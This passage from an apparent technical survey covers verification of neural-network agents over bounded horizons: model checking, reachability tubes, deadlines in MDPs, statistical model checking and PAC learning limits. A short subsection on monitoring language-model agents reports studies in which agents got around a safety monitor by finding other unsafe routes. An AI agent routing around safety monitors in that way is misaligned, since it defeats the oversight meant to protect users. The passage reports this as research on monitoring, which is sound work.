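| 39.5 | 1,302 | 1,109 |
| 40.0 | 1,761 | 2,167 |
| 40.5 | 1,552 | 3,435 |
| 43.5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The bounds stayed tight even after ten steps, which favours the monolithic method. The compositional method took about 170 seconds to go through the whole tree of choices, even in the easy cases.

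The networks and the horizon are the same in every row, yet the monolithic times range from less than a second to more than an hour. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the difficult cases lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starting positions. Rough bounds are enough to decide cases far from that boundary, but closer to it they are inconclusive and the solver has to search. Adding one step can also greatly increase the time. At 43.5 feet per second, the monolithic check took 8 seconds for k = 9 and more than an hour for k = 10. An engineer therefore can't predict from the horizon alone how long a check will take.

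At the lowest descent rate, the aircraft stayed safe throughout. At higher rates, it could enter the unsafe zone before recovering, and the faster the initial descent, the longer it stayed there.

For a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation at step 3. Every second, the system advises the pilot to climb, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, the weakest response in the model. The paper gives the state at step 3, and the other rows below follow from the paper's equations of motion. The last row assumes that the pilot keeps the same acceleration for another second.

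| Time (seconds) | Vertical separation (feet) | Climb rate (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | −22.5 |
| 1 | 110.5 | −14.5 |
| 2 | 100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 103.4 | 9.7 |

This path passes a check of the first two steps, with about an inch to spare, and fails at the third. The specification AX^k safe covers only the state at step k, so the same path violates it for k = 3 and satisfies it for k = 4. A positive result for k = 10 therefore doesn't mean ten safe seconds, because the aircraft could be unsafe at step 3 and safe again by step 10. Establishing ten safe seconds requires either all ten checks or the formula AG^10 safe. For the lowest descent rate, the monolithic method ran all ten separate checks in a total of less than two seconds.

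Even AG^10 safe would cover only one moment per second. Suppose the aircraft is 100.5 feet above the other aircraft, descending at 4 feet per second and accelerating upwards at g/4. A second later the separation is 100.5 feet again, so both states are safe, but halfway between them the separation is only 99.5 feet.

The checks also leave gaps in the starting conditions. Each one covers every initial separation between 129 and 133 feet but only one descent rate, so the results for 22.5 and 25.5 feet per second don't prove anything about 24.

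### Agents with memory

In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues tested their unrolling method on a recurrent agent with 16 hidden units whose task is to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum starts upright or leaning up to about 3 degrees right, and may already be moving further right. The agent can push left or right with a fixed force. The specification requires that the pendulum not lean too far left after n steps.

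The checks covered up to eight steps, using two ways of unrolling the network. With the limit at 18 degrees and n = 8, multiplying all inputs by their weights at the start took 693 seconds and produced a programme with 11,130 variables. Multiplying each input only when it was needed took 0.7 seconds and produced 4,970 variables.

The tool also found a fault after three steps. The pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it left three times in a row. The pendulum ends up leaning 2.6 degrees to the left and falling. A step in this task lasts 0.05 seconds, so the longest check covers 0.4 seconds.

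*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) replaces the unrolling with a recursive encoding that passes the agent's memory from step to step. The two-page abstract has no experiments, but Hosseini and colleagues later timed this method, the 2019 method and a newer one of their own on Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent lands a spacecraft in the wind. The agent they tested has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The specification requires the craft to tilt by less than a given angle, here 9 degrees, after exactly t steps. The table gives the times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check.

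| Steps (t) | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 160 | 99.2 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

Hosseini and colleagues claim that their method is an order of magnitude faster than the previous best. Their measurements support this for the first two steps, where simple bounds are enough to give an answer without a MILP. From step 4 onwards, the new method is between 1.3 and 4 times as fast as the 2023 method, depending on the step and the angle. By step 5, it is about 150 times as fast as the 2019 method, or more.

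How far ahead a check can look depends more on how quickly its running time grows with each step than on a constant speed-up. The 2019 method took almost five times as long to check 5 steps as to check 4. Between 5 and 10 steps, the 2025 method's running time grew by 50 to 60 per cent per step. If that growth continued, a 20-step check would take between 7 and 20 hours.

Hosseini and colleagues also checked teams of two and four agents that must spread out over an equal number of landmarks. They used two nested formulas, F^t G^t near and G^t F^t near, where "near" means the first agent is close to a landmark. Nesting adds the limits, so with t = 9 these formulas look 18 steps ahead. The checking time grew almost exponentially with t.

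The paper reports that the teams satisfy F^t G^t near and violate G^t F^t near, which is impossible for the same t because the first formula implies the second. If the agent stays near a landmark for t steps in a row, starting within the first t, that stay overlaps every stretch of t steps that the second formula covers. The paper's prose describes the two properties in the opposite order, so the formulas were probably swapped.

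### Why approximate tools lose precision over time

Instead of solving a MILP, a tool can compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then another for the states after two steps, and so on. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, explains that computing the exact sets is generally intractable for non-linear environments with neural policies. The tool therefore computes larger sets that are easier to describe, such as boxes. These sets form a tube around all possible paths.

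If the tube never touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for that many steps. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the tube also contains states that the system can't reach. Finding a real violation requires another method, such as simulation.

The tube often widens with every step, even when the system is settling down. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the agent outputs a = −x/2, and the environment moves x to x + a. Each step halves x. A method that stores only the range of each variable has x between −1 and 1 and a between −0.5 and 0.5. It computes that x + a lies between −1.5 and 1.5, because it doesn't store the fact that a always has the opposite sign to x.

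| Steps | Largest possible x | Largest x according to the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The agent steers the system towards 0, but the bounds are wide enough to allow for it drifting away. The error compounds because each step starts from the oversized range of the previous one.

The shape of the set can cause the same problem. For example, suppose a point in the plane starts somewhere in a square centred on the origin and rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. After one step, the possible positions form a square standing on its corner, and an upright box around it must be 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the tool rotates this whole box at the next step and draws another box around it, the width grows by the same factor. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square,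 although the true set of positions is that same square.

More generally, suppose a method multiplies the existing error by L at each step and adds a new error c. After t steps, the error is c(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)). With c = 0.01 and L = 1.5, it is about 66 after 20 steps. With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02. So a longer horizon is not always a problem, but L depends on the method as well as on the system. In the first example, the method multiplies the error by 1.5 at each step even though the system halves every distance.

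One remedy is to store relationships instead of ranges. If the tool records that a = −x/2, it can calculate x + a = x/2 exactly. Modern verifiers do this with linear bounds, which express the smallest and largest possible output as linear functions of the input. These bounds are exact for linear operations but not for a ReLU that may be active or inactive. If its input lies between −w and w, the tightest straight line above the ReLU equals w/2 at input 0, where the true output is 0. Doubling the width of the range doubles this gap, so a wide set produces larger new errors than a narrow one.

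*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways to handle several steps. Concrete reachability analysis computes a set for one step and uses it as the starting point for the next. Symbolic analysis combines several steps into one problem. In the rotation example, concrete analysis with boxes gives the factor of 32 even if it solves each step perfectly, because the error comes from the box. Symbolic analysis avoids this error, but the problem it has to solve gets larger with each added step.

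### The state of the tools in 2026

A yearly competition gives some idea of the horizons that developers now attempt. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which had four tools and twelve benchmark systems. All four tools compute over-approximations. VENMAS took part in an earlier edition. The table lists the time windows of three benchmarks and the number of decisions the network makes in each.

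| Benchmark | Requirement | Time window | Time between decisions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 5 s | 0.1 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, first controller | Stay within a box | 20 s | 1 s | 20 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, other two controllers | Reach a target region | 5 s | 0.5 s | 10 |
| Unicycle model of a car | Reach a target region | 10 s | 0.2 s | 50 |

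Fifty decisions is five times as many as the exact checks covered, but the problems differ. The pilot in the aircraft model had three choices every second, whereas the only disturbance in the unicycle benchmark is an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. The starting sets are also small. The unicycle begins in a square 0.05 units wide, about ten units from its target. The networks are small by current standards too. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the unicycle's network has a single hidden layer of 500.

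The tools limit the growth of their tubes by using more flexible shapes than boxes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets defined by polynomials and can have curved edges. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the environment. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Because a Taylor model describes continuous motion, it can also cover events between two decisions, such as the aircraft's brief dip below 100 feet.

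The tools are hard to compare because their models differ. For example, immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, although the benchmarks let it act only at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition is meant to survey the available tools rather than rank them.

Recent work tries to combine the speed of bounds with the precision of a search. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that existing tools can't yet handle the network sizes and non-linear dynamics of real autonomous systems. MILP-based tools don't scale to large networks, and tools that propagate sets lose too much precision.

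The CLIPPER algorithm represents all the steps up to the horizon as one graph. It replaces each non-linear part with a linear lower and upper bound and propagates these bounds through the whole graph. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of a state variable at some step or by treating a neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other. It then computes tighter bounds for each half and keeps splitting until it has proved every part safe or found a violation.

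CLIPPER represents all the steps in a single graph, so it preserves connections between steps that step-by-step methods lose. It can also process many parts of the problem at once on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they still call scalability the central obstacle. Splitting the problem into parts can restore precision, but the number of parts grows exponentially in the worst case.

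### How to choose the horizon

Some tasks have a natural horizon. The cruise-control benchmark asks whether the cars collide within five seconds of the front car braking, which at ten decisions per second means k = 50. In the aircraft encounter, the horizon is at least 25 steps, because the aircraft lose their horizontal separation after 25 seconds. The published checks end 15 seconds before that. The violation at step 3 came 22 seconds before the loss of separation, so it was a warning sign and not yet a near collision. If the compositional method's running time kept tripling, extending its check from 10 to 25 steps would take almost 80 years, although the monolithic method might do much better at low descent rates.

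An engineer can lower k, the number of steps checked, by making each step longer, but the check then inspects fewer moments and the model allows fewer decisions. Two horizons given in steps can be compared only after converting them to time.

When there is no deadline, the episode limit used in training is an obvious choice of bound. Gymnasium, the standard collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, ends a pendulum episode after 200 steps and a Lunar Lander episode after 1,000. The longest checks above cover 4 per cent of the pendulum episode and 1 per cent of the Lunar Lander episode. The limit is often just a convenience for training, so an agent that runs for longer in use may reach situations that neither the training nor the check included.

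In practice, the available computing time often determines the horizon. Akintunde and colleagues justify short checks on the grounds that bounded model checking has often found errors within a few steps. Their aircraft and pendulum examples fit this pattern, both failing at step 3. But a tool that checks only ten steps ahead can find only early errors, so its results can't show that late ones are rare. An agent that slowly drifts off course or drains its battery may show no error in the first ten steps.

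A bounded check can show whether a system with finitely many states is safe forever, if it covers enough steps. A number of steps k that is enough is called a completeness threshold. If the system has N states, the shortest path to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice, so it has at most N − 1 steps. The frozen lake has nine tiles and the agent has no memory, so eight steps are enough. The compositional check for k = 8, which took ten seconds, therefore proved that the trained agent never enters a hole, and the checks for nine and ten steps couldn't have found anything new.

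The threshold can be even lower for a particular policy. Under the lake policy shown in the paper, the agent can reach only seven tiles, all within four steps, so a four-step check would find any hole it could reach. But the cart-and-pole system has 2^128 states in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the general bound useless in practice.

Systems with real-valued states may keep reaching new states forever. Suppose x starts at 1 and halves at every step. If values below 0.001 are unsafe, the first violation occurs at step 10. If only values below 0.000001 are unsafe, it occurs at step 20. For every k, there is an unsafe set that the system first enters at step k + 1, so no single bound on the number of steps works for every unsafe set.

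For one fixed unsafe set, a threshold always trivially exists. It is the step of the first violation, or 0 if there is none. But no algorithm can compute such a threshold for every neural agent, because that algorithm would also decide unbounded safety, which is impossible.

Some continuous systems stop reaching new states, and a tool can test for this. After each step, Hosseini and colleagues compare the states the system can reach at that step with all those it could reach earlier. If none of them is new, the check up to that step covers the entire future.

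## Does a bound help when the environment is random or known only from samples?

Whether a step limit helps in a random environment depends on what the engineer knows. In a finite MDP with known probabilities, the problem is already decidable without a step limit, and adding one can make it harder. If the engineer can only watch runs, a step limit makes it possible to draw conclusions without knowing anything else about the environment.

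### Reaching a target with no deadline

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe action reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The risky action reaches the target with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails for good. Let x be the highest probability of ever reaching the target. The agent can choose either action, so x must satisfy two inequalities:

- x ≥ 0.5 + 0.5x (safe)
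- x ≥ 0.6 (risky)

The first inequality gives x ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is 1. The agent achieves it by always choosing the safe action.

For a larger MDP, the linear programme has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each action in each state. Its smallest solution gives the best probability from every state. The programme has no integer variables, and it doesn't need to count steps because, with no deadline, an agent that returns to a state faces the same choice as before.

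Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, but often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Most tools use value iteration instead. It starts with the value 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, and in each round replaces each non-target state's value with the best average value of its next states. After n rounds, a state's value is the best probability of reaching the target from it within n steps. In the example, the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on approach 1 but never reach it.

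The tool therefore has to decide when to stop. Stopping when the values barely change is unreliable. Suppose an agent reaches its target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays put. It eventually arrives with probability 1, but the tool's first two estimates of this probability are 0.001 and 0.001999. A tool that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would report about 0.002. According to Brázdil and colleagues, popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago.

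Newer methods also compute an upper bound and stop when the two bounds are close. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives its bounds from the probability that the agent reaches the target within k steps and the probability that it can still reach the target after k steps. In a Markov chain, the probability of ever reaching the target is at least the first number and at most the sum of the two. In the slow example, these simple bounds differ by less than 0.001 after 6,905 steps.

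Value iteration needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. However, *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that it often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common verification benchmarks.

### Why a deadline makes the best action depend on the time left

With one step left, the agent in the first example should take the risky action. With two steps left, it should try the safe action first and take the risky one only if that fails, which gives a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

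| Steps left | Best action now | Best probability | Probability if always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | risky | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | safe | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | safe | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 10 | safe | 0.9992 | 0.9990 |
| no deadline | safe | 1 | 1 |

A network can therefore follow the best plan only if the remaining time is one of its inputs.

Computing the plan takes little time for ordinary deadlines. Backward induction finds the best action with one step left, then with two, and so on, and each stage is one round of value iteration. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) notes that a step-bounded formula needs only a finite number of rounds, so there is no need to decide when to stop iterating. The frozen lake has nine tiles, four actions and three outcomes per action, so a round takes at most 108 multiplications. A deadline of a million steps takes about 108 million, which a laptop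 can do in seconds with rounded numbers.

The difficulty arises when the deadline is enormous compared with the description of the problem. A deadline of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write down, but no computer could carry out that many rounds. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that the following decision problem is EXPTIME-complete. Given an MDP, a starting state, a target, an action and a deadline H written in binary, decide whether an optimal policy for reaching the target within H steps can start with that action.

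EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. Backward induction takes polynomial time if H is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP.

The best first action can change repeatedly as the deadline grows. A two-state system, adapted from an example by Balaji and colleagues, shows this for the simpler task of being in a state t after exactly n steps. From state s, action a leads to s or t with equal probability, and action b always leads to t. From t, the agent always returns to s.

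| Steps (n) | Probability if a comes first | Probability if b comes first | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | b |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | a |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | b |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | a |

Here the best action depends only on whether n is odd. With more states, the pattern can be more complicated. Each round of value iteration takes averages and maxima. Balaji and colleagues prove that enough of these operations can simulate a program that adds, subtracts and compares counters. That program can simulate a Turing machine that runs for exponentially many steps, so choosing the first action can require knowing how the machine's computation ends.

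The exact values also become very long. On the frozen lake, each step multiplies the denominator by 3, so after a million steps it can have 477,122 digits. Rounding keeps the numbers short, but it can make it impossible to tell which of two nearly equal actions is better.

Deciding whether the agent can reach the target with probability 1 within H steps takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it can be there with probability 1 after exactly H steps is PSPACE-complete. In the first problem, if the agent can meet some deadline with probability 1, it can also reach the target with probability 1 within as many steps as there are states, so the algorithm never needs to consider more steps than that.

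### The frozen lake with a deadline

If each of the three possible moves has probability 1/3, the policy from the lake example reaches the goal with probability 1, and a deadline shows how long that takes.

| Deadline (steps) | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4/81, about 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.384 |
| 13 | 0.520 |
| 20 | 0.734 |
| 50 | 0.979 |
| 59 | 0.990 |
| none | 1 |

The first row is easy to check. The agent must go from tile 1 to 2 or 4, then to 5, then to 6 or 8, and then to 9. That makes four paths, each with probability 1/81.

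The average number of steps follows from four equations. Tiles 2 and 4 have the same prospects, and so do tiles 6 and 8. Let a be the average from tile 1, b from tile 2 or 4, c from tile 5, and d from tile 6 or 8. Then:

- a = 1 + (a + 2b)/3
- b = 1 + (a + b + c)/3
- c = 1 + (b + 2d)/3
- d = 1 + (c + d)/3

The solution is d = 6.75, c = 10.5, b = 15 and a = 16.5, so the agent takes 16.5 steps on average. Half of all runs finish within 13 steps, but a few long ones raise the average.

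Unlike the agent with the safe and risky actions, this agent doesn't need to know how much time it has left. If a fall into a hole is final, no other policy has a better chance of reaching the goal in time, whatever the deadline. But the deadline still affects the verdict. "The agent reaches the goal within k steps with probability at least 0.99" is false for k = 58 and true for k = 59. In the non-deterministic model, AF^k goal is false for every k, so the engineer needs the probabilities to make a useful promise about meeting a deadline.

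### Estimating a probability from runs

If the system has too many states to check exhaustively, or exists only as a simulator, an engineer can use statistical model checking, which means running the trained policy many times and counting the runs that satisfy the property. If the property has a bound of k steps, each run gives a definite yes or no after k steps.

By Hoeffding's inequality, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. On the lake, an estimate from this many ten-step runs would fall within 0.01 of 0.384 at least 95 per cent of the time.

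The formula doesn't contain the number of states. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample, not the population. The length and speed of the runs still affect how long checking takes. If each run takes a minute, 18,445 runs take almost 13 days on one machine.

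The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so an estimate to within 0.001 needs about 1.84 million runs. Rare failures also require many runs. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce this number by making failures more frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards.

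The method works for neural policies of any size. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version called deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues proposed in 2022. At each step, the network picks the action and a simulated MDP draws the next state. The network can be a black box, but the engineer needs an executable model of the environment, and the estimate applies only to that model.

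*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends such runs for checking a network that imitates an expert policy, because the share of states in which the two agree can be misleading. A network might copy the expert everywhere on a frozen lake except in one state, where its action leads into a hole. On the nine-tile lake, a policy that went right instead of left on tile 2 would still agree with the original on six of the seven tiles, but would reach the goal with probability 4/9 instead of 1. The paper plots estimates from up to 100 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 runs estimate the average of a reward between 0 and 1 only to within 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence.

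Simulated runs can't replace a check of all paths if part of the environment is non-deterministic. In the aircraft model, the pilot may choose among three accelerations. Suppose the simulator picks one at random each time, and only one of the 59,049 sequences of ten choices leads to a violation. Then 18,445 runs would all miss that sequence with probability 0.73. Brázdil and colleagues warn that making the choices at random, or trying a sample of policies, gives only a lower bound on the highest achievable probability.

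### Why a stopped run can't refute "eventually"

If an engineer stops each run after a thousand steps and counts those that haven't reached the goal as failures of F goal, the estimated probability of F goal could be far too low, because some of those runs might have reached the goal later.

In an example by Daca and colleagues, half of the runs go straight to a target r, and the other half enter a pair of states, t and u. A run that moves between t and u for a long time may be stuck there, or u may have an exit to r that the agent takes once in a billion visits. The probability of reaching r is 0.5 without the exit and 1 with it, because every run that enters the pair then eventually leaves. An engineer who sees no exit cannot rule one out, however long they watch, because it could be even rarer.

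Knowing the minimum transition probability p_min removes this difficulty. Any exit from the pair has probability at least p_min. If an exit exists, the chance that the agent misses it in at least k transitions from each of t and u is at most (1 − p_min)^k. The table shows how many observations reduce this chance to 1 per cent.

| p_min | Observations needed from each state |
|---|---|
| 1/3, as on the lake | 12 |
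| 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.000001 | about 4.6 million |

A run can pass through several sets of states that look closed before it reaches one that is. Daca and colleagues therefore require more observations each time the run finds a new candidate set, which keeps the total error below the chosen limit. Once the run enters a closed set, the algorithm can decide whether the run satisfies any given LTL formula, because the run will visit every state in the set infinitely often with probability 1.

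Earlier methods needed more information, such as the whole graph of possible transitions or the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which is as hard to compute as the probability itself. One method fixed the length of the runs in advance from p_min and the number of states, but this length grows exponentially with the number of states. Daca and colleagues' method can stop a run early if the run soon settles into a small closed set of states. In their experiments, it was faster than the earlier statistical methods on most benchmarks.

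The engineer still has to find p_min. If the model is written as a program, the engineer can often read it off the program text without building the full state space. For a robot outdoors, nobody knows the probability of the rarest event that matters. If the wind varies continuously, each individual next state may have probability zero, in which case there is no smallest non-zero probability.

MDPs are also difficult because the highest probability of satisfying a property is a maximum over all policies. Brázdil and colleagues obtain statistical lower and upper bounds on this maximum without a step limit, whereas most statistical methods handle only step-bounded or discounted properties. Palasamudram and colleagues cite *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) as showing that learning with a PAC guarantee is possible when p_min is known.

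### Guaranteed bounds for neural policies

If the MDP is finite, an algorithm can query the network in every state the agent can reach and build the resulting Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024) do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* for policies that may choose actions at random. They combine the MDP, the trained policy and a PCTL formula into a model that the model checker Storm can verify.

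That model has to include the policy's random choices. Suppose the agent from the first example picks the safe action with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.1. Its probability p of ever reaching the target satisfies p = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5p) + 0.1 × 0.6, so p is about 0.927. Checking only the most likely action would give 1.

An algorithm can't query every state if the states are real-valued. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the state space into cells. For each cell, a neural-network verifier finds every action the network might choose there. The method then assumes the worst of these actions and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the agent could land in. This gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

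In their explanatory example, an agent in a slippery world with a pit moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the pit lies to the right of a cell, and the upper bounds on the probability of falling in are 0.02 from the cell above, 0.05 from the cell to the left and 0.05 from the cell below. Heading up gives a bound of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.124, and heading right gives 0.712. If the network sends the agent right from even a small part of the cell, the bound for the whole cell is 0.712.

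Katz and colleagues reduce this error by splitting cells in which the network might choose more than one action. They apply the method to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The system would count as unsafe under an ordinary reachability check if it could reach a collision, however unlikely.

A deadline can keep such bounds useful. Suppose the cells are too coarse to rule out that the agent stays near the pit, where it has a 1 per cent chance of falling in at each step. The bound is then 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.634 for 100 steps. Without a deadline it is 1, even if the real agent moves away from the pit immediately.

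Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build the deadline into their definition of safety in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*. Their robot has linear dynamics with Gaussian noise at each step. A state is (p, k)-safe if a robot starting there has a probability of at most p of being in an unsafe position after k steps. Read literally, the definition, like AX^k in the aircraft experiment, covers only step k and not the steps before it.

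For each pair of cells, their algorithm uses binary search to compute an upper bound on the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. A solver checks whether any starting point in the first cell could give a probability as high as the candidate value, and the algorithm then halves the remaining range. With 100 cells and a precision of 0.01, that takes seven solver calls for each of 10,000 pairs. The algorithm then combines the one-step bounds to get bounds for two steps, three steps and so on up to the deadline.

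These one-step bounds can add up to more than 1, because each may come from a different starting point in the cell. Suppose one part of a cell leads to a second cell with probability 0.9, and another part leads to a third cell with probability 0.9. The two bounds sum to 1.8. If the bounds summed to 1.8 at every step, a failure bound of 0.001 would exceed 1 after 12 steps and become uninformative.

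Sun and colleagues therefore merge destination cells that are far enough apart. No single starting point can make both likely, so the bound for the merged cell is only slightly above the larger of the two. With a threshold of 0.01, the merged bound is 0.91 instead of 1.8. They also split cells to get tighter bounds, but this creates more pairs to check.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses finite MDPs as abstractions of controllers with continuous states, assuming each state has finitely many possible successors. Bacci and Parker (2022) extend this kind of analysis to stochastic policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Because a network's action probabilities vary within a cell, they use interval MDPs, which give each transition a range of probabilities.

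For example, suppose a car's network brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout a cell. If the car avoids a collision with probability 0.99 when it brakes and 0.8 when it doesn't, the overall probability of avoiding one lies between 0.933 and 0.971. The check can guarantee only 0.933. But if the model is right, this guarantee doesn't have the 5 per cent chance of being wrong that an estimate from runs has.

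### Monitoring an agent without a model

For an agent that browses the web or works with people, there may be no usable model or faithful simulator. An engineer can still attach a monitor, a program that reads the events of the actual run and updates a verdict after each one. The table shows when the monitor can reach a final verdict while the run continues.

| Formula | Confirms it | Refutes it |
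|---|---|---|
| G ¬hole | never | when the agent enters a hole |
| F goal | when the agent arrives | never |
| F^k goal | when the agent arrives | after k steps without the goal |
| G (alarm → F stop) | never | never |
| G (alarm → F^5 stop) | never | when five steps pass after an alarm without a stop |

Even without a deadline, the monitor can refute F goal under the finite-path reading if the task ends before the agent reaches the goal. But if the agent keeps asking for more time, the monitor can't show that the agent will never finish.

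To prevent a violation, the monitor has to check an action before the agent carries it out. For instance, it can block an attempt to read data before login. But blocking single actions doesn't make every later state safe. A drone may fly further from its base at every step without breaking a rule, until it no longer has enough battery to return. To prevent this, the monitor has to predict how much battery the return flight will use, which requires at least a rough model.

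Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in these agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent.

In a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Even if agents found no other routes, a monitor that catches each unsafe action independently with probability 0.94 would catch all of 20 such actions only 29 per cent of the time.

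These percentages come from single studies in narrow domains. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

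## Why can an agent learn bounded objectives with guarantees, but not unbounded ones?

A learning algorithm observes finitely many transitions, so it can miss one that is rare enough. Such a transition hardly affects an agent's chances of reaching its goal within 100 steps, but it can decide whether an agent with unlimited time ever gets there. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can give a sample-efficient PAC guarantee for an LTL formula in every finite MDP if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any path determine whether the path satisfies the formula.

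### What the guarantee requires

A learning algorithm has two parts in their definition. One part chooses which action to try next, or returns the agent to the start. The other turns the N observed transitions into a policy π. Let V(π) be the probability that a path under π satisfies the formula, and V* the highest probability that any policy achieves. The algorithm is PAC if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

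P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability concerns the luck of the sampling, while V(π) concerns what happens when the agent later uses the finished policy.

The algorithm is sample-efficient if N grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The polynomial may depend on the formula, and therefore on H. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm isn't given them. The same algorithm must work in every finite MDP, however the engineer labels the states.

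The theorem also covers algorithms that can sample a next state from any state and action they choose, which an agent in a real environment can't do. So the theorem doesn't depend on remote states being hard to reach.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for reachability or safety. Their definition of a PAC algorithm lets it output a new policy in every round and limits the total number of rounds in which that policy is worse than ε-optimal.

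### Two environments that the learner can't tell apart

Consider three states: a starting state g, a goal h and a trap q. Once the agent enters h or q, it stays there. In g it has two actions, and their effects depend on which of two environments the agent is in.

| | Action a₁ in g | Action a₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | to h with probability p, otherwise stay | to q with probability p, otherwise stay |
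| Second environment | to q with probability p, otherwise stay | to h with probability p, otherwise stay |

An agent that always picks the right action reaches h with probability 1, while one that always picks the wrong action ends up in q with probability 1. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, but it can tell after a single exit from g. If p = 0.000001, the learner needs about 3 million tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exit.

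Before the first exit, the observations have the same distribution in both environments, so they don't show which action is right. Whichever action the agent takes when it leaves g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other, so for any policy the learner returns at this point, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first environment succeeds with probability only 0.1 in the second. The learner can only guess, and in at least one environment it guesses wrong at least half the time.

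The chance of seeing no exit in N transitions is at least (1 − p)^N. In that environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. For this to be no more than δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

| p | Minimum number of transitions for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |
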